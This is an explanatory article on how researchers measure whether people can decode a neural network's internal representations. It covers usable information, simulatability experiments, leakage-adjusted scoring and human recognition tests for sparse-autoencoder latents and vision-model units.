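# How to measure whether humans can decode a model's internal representations

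## What does it mean for a person to be able to decode an internal representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights fixed during training, and passes the results to the next layer. An activation, or internal state, is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position while the network processes a particular input. In a language model, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or a piece of one. An activation in a large language model has thousands of components, and nobody can tell what they mean by reading them.

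Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a vector encodes, often by splitting it into units and studying them one at a time. The obvious unit is the neuron, a single component of the vector. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn et al., 2023) treats the activations of a layer with N neurons as points in an N-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cars and cats, so researchers also look for other directions in the space that respond to only one thing. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction in the set is a sparse-autoencoder latent, and each latent is active on only a few inputs.

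A latent has no name, so researchers give a reader, who may be a person or a machine, an explanation in place of the raw vector. "Explanation" is a general term that covers labels, sets of inputs that strongly activate the latent, heat maps and paragraphs of English.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to predict one property directly from the activation vector, without using the explanation. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, without altering the network. The probes' error rate in naming the object in the picture fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed.

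### Three claims in one verb

A sentence such as "the state encodes the object in the picture" can mean three things. The first is that the information is present, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the object from the state vector. The second is that a program of practical size, such as a linear probe, can use the vector to identify the object correctly in new pictures. The third is that a person can identify the object when given the vector or an explanation of it. Researchers easily switch between these meanings in papers because "encode" covers all three.

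Language models are an extreme case of the gap. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design of a language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. That single vector therefore contains all the information in the prompt. "Almost surely" means that, for randomly drawn starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps, the probability of a collision, where two prompts produce the same state, is zero. Exceptions require contrived conditions, such as giving two tokens the same embedding or rounding the numbers coarsely. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

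Recovering the prompt from a model's hidden states is hard even for an algorithm, and nobody expects a person to read a single word of it directly from the numbers. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the exact text by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state, but it needs the model and the states at every position of a layer. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of inversion by gradient search, also describes the problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute.

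### Why mutual information measures only presence

The standard measure of how much a state X tells an observer about a property Y is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen X. This ideal observer is a problem because it can undo any reversible function f applied to the state, so I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y) for every such f.

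In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested how reversible encoders affect a linear classifier's accuracy. A linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top half of a handwritten digit identifies the digit correctly about 85% of the time. They trained a reversible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible, and a new classifier trained on the encoder's output was less accurate than one trained on pixels. Other reversible encoders raised the accuracy. Mutual information stayed the same throughout, so a training reward based on it need not produce readable states.

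Information can be present in a representation without being easy to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as a hexadecimal dump. The dump contains no less information, but it wouldn't help someone who has to run from the lion. Their probe results show the same difference. Processing cannot add information about the object (the data-processing inequality), so the last layer of ResNet-50 cannot contain more of it than the pixels do. Yet the linear probe's error drops by about two thirds with depth, because later layers make the answer easier for a linear probe to extract.

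Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if the language model BERT gives every sentence distinct states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Measuring that amount therefore reveals a property of the language and nothing about BERT. In their estimates for Turkish, BERT's states appeared to carry 0.13 bits less information about a word's part of speech than simple vectors that ignore context. The true mutual information cannot be lower, because an ideal observer could compute the simple vector from BERT's state. The estimate was lower because the probes, fitted on a finite amount of text, could not do the same. The researchers conclude that the field should measure "ease of extraction", but they leave the definition to others.

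### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They replace the ideal observer with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to compute. Each predictor takes either a state x or nothing at all (written ∅) and returns probabilities for Y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty, −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the state. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest penalty without the state. Usable information is the difference:

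I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information again. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a human reader gets close to zero bits from it until somebody decrypts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also develops the idea that information depends on the observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is noise to any reader who has limited computing power and lacks the seed.

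The limits on V matter for machine readers too. A common way to show that a network implements an algorithm is to find a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also found maps that scored 100% on a standard language task in models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the accuracy came from the maps.

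### A worked example: two coin flips

Suppose a state stores two independent fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. The property is Y = a XOR b, which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Y is 1 half the time, so H(Y) = 1 bit. An observer who sees both flips and can compute any function of them has no uncertainty left about Y, so the mutual information between the state and Y is 1 bit.

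If the reader is logistic regression, the usual linear probe, it predicts that Y = 1 with probability σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are equally likely and have Y = 0, 1, 1, 0. When all three parameters are zero, the prediction is always one half. A small increase in w₁ then improves the prediction on (1,0) and worsens it on (1,1) by the same amount. The same holds for w₂, and a small change in c improves the prediction on two states and worsens it equally on the other two. The slope of the penalty is therefore zero there, and since the penalty is a convex function of the parameters, no other setting does better. The best logistic regression predicts one half for every state, so its penalty is 1 bit and it gains 0 bits from the state.

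Recoding the state as (a, a XOR b) leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because the recoding is reversible. But logistic regression can now come arbitrarily close to extracting the full bit by putting a large weight on the second component.

| Reader | What the reader sees | Gain about a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | (a, b) | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression | (a, b) | 0 bits |
| Logistic regression | (a, a XOR b) | 1 bit |
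| Person who does not know the rule | (a, b) | about 0 bits |
| Person told "answer 1 if they differ" | (a, b) | 1 bit |

The scoring rule also matters, because a study that reports accuracy and one that reports bits can reach different conclusions about a linear reader of the same state. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever at least one flip is 1 gets three of the four states right, which is 25 percentage points better than guessing. In bits, logistic regression gains nothing by leaning toward this rule, because it loses at least as many bits on the fourth state, where it is confidently wrong, as it gains on the other three.

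In the last row of the table, the sentence "answer 1 if they differ" is the same for every state, so it contains no information about any particular value of Y. It helps the person by adding a predictor to the set they can compute. Printing a XOR b next to the raw flips would help equally, by changing the state into a form the person can already use. Explanations of real activations help in both ways. A label for a latent teaches the reader a rule that covers many inputs, while an English description of one activation recodes that activation.

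### Human decodability as uplift

Human decodability is how much better a specified group of people does at a specified recovery task, within a specified time, with the explanation than without it. If A is the share of correct answers:

human decodability = A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)

This has the form of usable information, with people in place of V and accuracy in place of bits. The baseline is stricter because people in the baseline condition see everything the others see, including the question and whatever part of the input the task reveals, except the explanation. *Conditional probing* (2021) similarly measures what a representation adds to a baseline the probe already has.

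Xu and colleagues require that every reader in V be free to ignore the state, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. People cannot always ignore a misleading explanation, so human decodability can be negative. Experimenters also cannot search over everything a person could conceivably do, as they can with a probe's weights, so an experiment measures only how well its participants did at the time.

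Studies of self-explanations, in which a language model explains its own answer, use this kind of score. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask other language models to predict how a model will answer a related question, with and without its explanation. They divide the gain in accuracy by 1 − A(without explanation), the largest improvement possible. A rise from 70% to 85% scores 0.5, as does a rise from 90% to 95%. The ratio becomes noisy when the baseline is high. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the before-and-after comparison with human participants too.

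Scoring against a baseline can understate how easy a model is to predict. This happened in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's explanations and behaviour to agree. When the training acted on behaviour, predictors' accuracy without an explanation rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model had become easier to predict, which held down the explanation's normalised score. Uplift measures what the explanation adds, so a state that people could read without help would score zero. Judging how readable the state is therefore requires the accuracies with and without the explanation, as well as the difference between them.

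The reader, the task and the time limit belong in the definition because the score changes with each of them. If there were two hundred coin flips instead of two, a person who knows the rule and is asked whether the number of ones is odd would fail in five seconds and probably succeed in five minutes. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists time pressure and the user's expertise among the factors that may determine what kind of explanation a task needs. It notes that a decision at a hospital bedside allows only moments, whereas a scientist may spend hours. Choosing the human reader is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

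### Plausibility and faithfulness

Decodability is similar to two older criteria for explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that papers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

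A decodability test compares the reader's answer with a fact about the state or the model, rather than measuring whether the reader likes the explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the plausibility of an explanation did not correlate with how precisely it let people infer the model's other answers. Faithfulness also differs from decodability, because it does not require a human reader. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could predict an output from them.

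An explanation can improve people's decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible, so they make better decisions about when to rely on the model, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with its reasoning. The maps would help users judge whether an output is correct, but not identify which words influenced it. A decodability score therefore supports a claim about the model's internal state only if the task tests people's knowledge of that state.

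Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This seems right when people rate explanations. The argument is weaker when people predict the model's output, because their predictions can be checked against what the model does. Mayne and colleagues use such a prediction task to measure faithfulness. But good predictions show that an explanation describes the model's reasoning correctly only under a further assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption as the claim that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but two different computations can agree on every input an experimenter tries.

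### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do a real task better with an explanation. One baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. For internal states, the equivalent evaluation would have an auditor search a model for a hidden fault with and without labels on its latents.

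Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants may predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to alter the output. They may also pick the better of two explanations, but this measures plausibility, so a study can involve people without testing decodability.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as the sparsity of a model, instead of testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

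Most published work on explainability and interpretability has not been tested with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to either topic. Only 253 contained terms that suggested humans were involved in the evaluation, and 128, or 0.7%, had run a human study of some kind. A keyword search will miss some human studies, but the true share would reach 10% only if the search had missed more than nine in ten of them.

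## Can people predict what a model will do after reading an explanation of it?

One way to test whether an explanation has taught people anything about a model is to ask them to predict the model's outputs. The experimenter can check their predictions just by running the model. Researchers call a reader's success at this task simulatability.

In the learning phase of a typical study, participants see a set of inputs and the model's output for each. Some also see an explanation of each output, such as a list of the words that influenced it. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's outputs on new inputs, usually without explanations. The score is the difference in accuracy between participants who learned with explanations and those who learned without them. Like human decodability, this score is an uplift, but it measures how well people predict the model's output rather than how well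 they recover the content of its internal state.

This procedure tests forward simulation, in which participants see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict what the model will do when the experimenter changes the input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes about penguins too. Counterfactual simulation requires participants to know how the model behaves near one input, whereas forward simulation requires a rule that carries over to unrelated inputs. Participants can also take a shortcut in the counterfactual task by assuming that the change made no difference.

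Both tests are still in use. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to rationales that language models write about themselves. Human studies are hard to scale, so some researchers now use language models as the simulators. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this practice.

### Apartments, film reviews and foxes

An early large study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), recruited 1,250 people online and used a linear regression that estimates apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. The regression is simple enough to print in full, since it multiplies each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Four groups saw a version with either two or eight features, with the coefficients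 either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments, and in the main comparison both versions gave the same price after rounding, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it looked to them.

After ten practice apartments, participants estimated what the model would predict for each new apartment before seeing the model's answer. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature version came closest. People who saw all eight coefficients had the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no coefficients. Both results held when 750 new participants repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but the researchers had planned only the two-feature comparison in advance.

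Anyone with the eight coefficients and a calculator could have predicted every price exactly. The participants had all the information but could not do the sum in their heads. Usable information, unlike mutual information, takes this kind of limit on the reader into account.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference essentially disappeared. They suspect that seeing the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

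Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, moved the test to neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made 2,166 predictions. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

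- LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the features with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same prediction very likely.
- The prototype method shows the most similar case that the model has stored.
- The decision-boundary method shows a few edits that would flip the output.
- The composite combines all of these.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how an edit to an input would affect the model's output, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

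Hase and Bansal also balanced the data so that the model was right on half of the test inputs. The review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary data a participant could match that score by giving the correct label for every review, without knowing anything about the model. For the same reason, half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's prediction.

Only two effects were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from about 71%, and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, from about 63%. Even these could still be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal compared the five methods by type of data and again by type of test. That makes twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty would look like a real effect by chance. The study was also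 too small to show that the other explanations were useless. For example, the composite raised accuracy on reviews by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 11 points either way. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they did.

Two test items show what an explanation has to contain to be helpful. In the first, the classifier rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given those two words most of the positive weight, which suggested that the output would stay the same, and it did. Five of six answers were correct after people saw the LIME or prototype explanation, compared with three of six before. In the second item, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output flipped to negative. Anchor's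 rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output likely, which didn't indicate what would happen without that word. Only seven of thirteen answers across all the methods were correct.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object to designs in which the same people always see the explanations second, because practice alone could raise the second score. They therefore assigned each participant to only one condition in their own study of image classifiers. Of the 1,150 people they gathered data from, 723 passed the screening for the three tasks. Participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs on seven new pictures without explanations, and repeated this twice. The explanations were heat maps highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced the output. A control group saw maps of the visually striking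 parts of the picture, which were unrelated to the model.

The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Without explanations, participants predicted its outputs correctly 61.6% of the time, averaged over the three rounds. With maps from a method called Grad-CAM, they reached 82.5%, the largest gain in any of these studies. The maps also helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that sorts leaves into two plant families, but the gain was smaller. On the third task, where a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six methods helped. The control maps made little difference on any task, so the gains did not come simply from having something extra to look at.

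Colin and colleagues report these results as a ratio, accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. Grad-CAM scores 1.34 on the huskies and wolves. A ratio and a difference can rank the same results differently. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.20 and a rise from 80% to 90% gives 1.13, although both are gains of ten points.

They attribute the failure on foxes to heat maps showing people where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still does not know whether the classifier responds to their shape, colour or size. In support of this, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike on the fox task than on the others. But there were only three tasks, and many other differences between them could explain the result. The ranking of the methods also changed between tasks. Plain saliency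 maps gave no significant help with the wolves but scored joint highest on the leaves, so a method that scores well on one model may not score well on another.

### Models that explain their own answers

Language models can write explanations in plain English, which should be easier to use than a heat map. Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to these explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It generated the explanation that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to the same question about pork belly, but it answered no.

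Their main score, precision, is the share of related questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, counting only questions that the explanation settles. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. An explanation can score high on precision by being narrow, so they also measure generality, which is higher when the questions it settles are more varied. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" settles a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Neither score compares readers who have the explanation with readers who don't, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations helped.

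In January 2026, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compared people's predictions with and without explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They recruited 28 students, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either the reasoning it wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups freely. The rest changed the original question in a set way, such as replacing "all" with "some" or reversing an assumption.

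The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 15 more correct answers. The study reports no significance test, and two independent samples of that size would often differ by two points by chance. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on the type of follow-up. The students' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy is stronger than these figures support.

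Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, did the same task as judges, using explanations from three models. Their gains looked much larger than the students', at about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the results are not directly comparable, because the students had to answer every question, while the judges could decline and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

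One of their conditions shows how much this matters. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4's written reasoning on follow-ups that GPT-3.5 had produced:

| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy on those it answered | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy, counting refusals as wrong | 48.8% | 69.3% |

The last row gives a gain of 20.5 points, but about half of it comes from the judge answering more questions. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have been about 69% without the explanation and 79% with it. That 10-point gain would still be well above the students' gain of two points. The judges may make better use of the explanations than people do, but the published figures overstate the difference.

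The judges' predictions also often differed from the students'. On the questions that both answered, the weaker judge agreed with the students about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, and the stronger judge about 57% of the time. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

The students' written reasons help explain their small gain. They did well when the explanation contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, such as the fact that some American pupils qualify for free school lunches. When the follow-up was almost the same as the original question, they could usually predict the answer anyway. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not mention, they remained unsure. Some explanations led people away from a correct answer. One student read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that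 GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

These studies either hide the explanations during the test or ask about an input other than the one explained. Otherwise the explanation can reveal the answer, a problem called label leakage. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the probability that the model assigned to its output, so anyone who sees it next to the test input can read off the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine a heat map that only encodes the model's output, which would let people predict that output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

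Hiding the explanation is less useful when a researcher wants to know whether the explanation of one particular answer fits that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore leave the explanation in view and adjust the score. They use a language model, T5, as the reader, and have it predict the explained model's output three times. It sees only the input, then only the explanation, and then both. If T5 gets the output right from the explanation alone, that explanation counts as leaking. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, they calculate

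D = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

and the leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two values of D, however many explanations each group contains.

Suppose there are 100 explanations, of which 80 leak:

| Group | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
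| All 100 together | 72 (72%) | 90 (90%) | +18 points |

The ordinary uplift is 18 points, mostly because leaking explanations are so common. The adjusted score is lower, at (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, because explanations that did not give away the answer made predictions worse and count for half of the score instead of a fifth.

The adjustment makes a large difference on real data. Hase and colleagues tested explanations on multiple-choice questions about common sense. With human-written explanations, T5 predicted 90.1% of the outputs correctly, and the adjusted score was 14.7 points. With explanations that one model generated itself, accuracy was higher, at 92.3%, but the adjusted score was −1.3, not distinguishable from zero. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same method had an accuracy of 99.97% and an adjusted score of 4.3.

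A good explanation can still leak the answer, because a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. The human explanations leaked an estimated 85% or so of the time on the first task and 97% on the second, based on tests with T5.

The adjusted score reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it. An explanation that consisted only of the answer would fall into the leaking group and still raise D there. The non-leaking group has the opposite bias, since it contains only explanations from which T5 guessed the output wrongly, and misleading explanations are more likely to end up in it. The classification also depends on the reader. When three of the researchers took T5's place for 600 examples, they could name the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. Their scores for individual examples correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29, where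 1 would be perfect agreement). The adjusted score is therefore more useful for comparing explanation methods with the same reader than for estimating how much a person would learn.

### Predicting outputs and knowing the state

Even a test without leakage measures knowledge of the model's behaviour, which people can have without knowing what the internal state encodes. Participants who noticed the snow in the heat maps could predict the husky and wolf classifier's outputs quite well, but they did not learn which neurons respond to snow, which layer those neurons are in, or whether the network's state also encodes the animal's species. A probe might well recover the species from an activation even though the output depends mainly on the background. People who only have to predict outputs have no reason to check this.

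Self-explanations are even less direct evidence of the model's internal state, because researchers compare them only with the model's other answers. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth examined activations in their studies. Even perfect predictions would not show that the model computed its answers the way it described, since different computations can give the same answers.

A person can also know what a unit encodes without being able to predict the output. In the earlier example, a state stores two coin flips, a and b. Suppose the model outputs a XOR b. A participant who has decoded the first component perfectly can read the value of a every time. But whatever that value is, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the participant's predictions are no better than guessing and the simulatability score is zero. The score would rise only if the participant also decoded the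 second component and learned how the model combines the two.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found something similar with real participants. They asked 173 crowdworkers to predict whether a classifier built on BERT, or a simpler linear one, would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. The workers then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. During training, one group working with BERT saw highlighted words and a list of the 40 words most strongly associated with the two labels. The words came from a linear model that imitated BERT.

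This group predicted BERT's outputs correctly 55.7% of the time, no better than the 57.1% of a group without explanations. But in the test phase, when the explanations were no longer visible, their edits flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4% for the other group. They had learned which words push the classifier toward each label, but not how it weighs all the words in a review. Arora and colleagues designed the editing task to detect this kind of partial knowledge.

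The experiment is only an analogy for decoding an internal state, because the words in a hotel review are inputs rather than internal units. It does show that people's failure to predict a model's outputs is weak evidence that they have learned nothing about its parts. An experimenter has to ask people about a specific unit to find out whether they know what it encodes.

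## Can people recognise what an internal unit responds to?

Asking people to describe a unit tests their vocabulary as well as their understanding. A participant may see what a set of images has in common, such as an unusual texture, without having a word for it. In a recognition test, people instead choose between options, click on a picture or move a slider, and the experimenter compares their answers with how the unit responds.

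### Finding the word that does not belong

An early test of this kind used topic models, statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, but training doesn't guarantee that the most probable words make sense together. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) invented the word-intrusion task in *Reading Tea Leaves* to test whether they do.

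Participants see six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily pick "apple". The score, called model precision, is the share of participants who pick the intruder. A random guess is right one time in six. Eight people judged each set, and if all of them guessed at random, four or more would find the intruder only about 3% of the time.

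A topic can score low even when people recognise its theme. One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder. They had recognised the political theme, but "taxis" was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored close to zero. If the topic had had no theme, their choices would have been scattered.

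The score also depends on where the intruder comes from. Of the three kinds of topic model Chang and colleagues compared, the correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but it did worst on word intrusion. They suggest some of its intruders came from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot.

Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words fit together, but not whether the model assigns the topic to the right documents. Chang and colleagues tested this by showing people a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics, one of which had a low probability for that document under the model. People's choices matched the model's topic assignments more often for narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, than for the encyclopedia article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. Researchers have since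 adapted intruder detection to sparse-autoencoder latents, using language models to pick the intruder.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a recognition test for units in the image classifier InceptionV1 (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. The outputs of one filter form a grid called a channel. Each channel counts as a unit, and its activation is the average over the grid.

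The explanation is a set of reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then see two new photographs, one from each extreme, and choose the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The experiment compared ordinary photographs with synthetic images as references. A program makes the synthetic images by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% without any references. Photographs helped more, even though supporters of synthetic images argue that synthetic images isolate what a unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog too.

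A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references. Participants were right 91% of the time with the full set of photographs and 73% of the time with only one strongly activating photograph. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct image for a difficult unit, and could not explain how the participants did it.

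### Nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. There were two reasons to expect scale to help. Having more units reduces the need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things, and models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's.

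The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 participants on 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which excluded, for example, people who failed obvious trials or answered too quickly. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both.

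Each unit received 30 responses that counted, so the ranking of individual units is rough. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, chance alone can put its measured score anywhere from about 66% to 94%. The average for a model is more precise. Its margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, given 84 units and the standard deviation of about 15 points found in a pilot. The study was designed to detect differences of 10 points, so it could have missed a small benefit from scale. It also covers a narrow range of model sizes, since 89 million parameters is small by current standards.

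Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures, and Klindt and colleagues used it to check an image-similarity measure that replaces human participants.

### Choosing by elimination

The weakly activating references can let a participant find the answer without knowing what activates the unit. If these references all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer.

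*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this shortcut on two models from the 2023 study. The researchers kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. If people had been relying only on the strong references, they should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

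In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above its own, so comparing the models this way reverses their order. But they differ by only about 3 points either way, and each score and baseline has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, so neither order is well supported.

Whether elimination should count as a shortcut is also debatable. Some units have negative activations, and someone who knows that corn strongly suppresses a unit knows something about that unit. Still, the higher baseline is a reason not to treat 83% as a measure of how well people recognise what *activates* a unit.

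### Later models

Researchers have tested later vision models, but with different tasks. Colin and colleagues compared four general-purpose models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) with two transformers trained only to classify labelled images. The units were sparse-autoencoder latents from a late layer. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit, heat maps of where the unit was active in each, and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the unit to be active in a new photograph.

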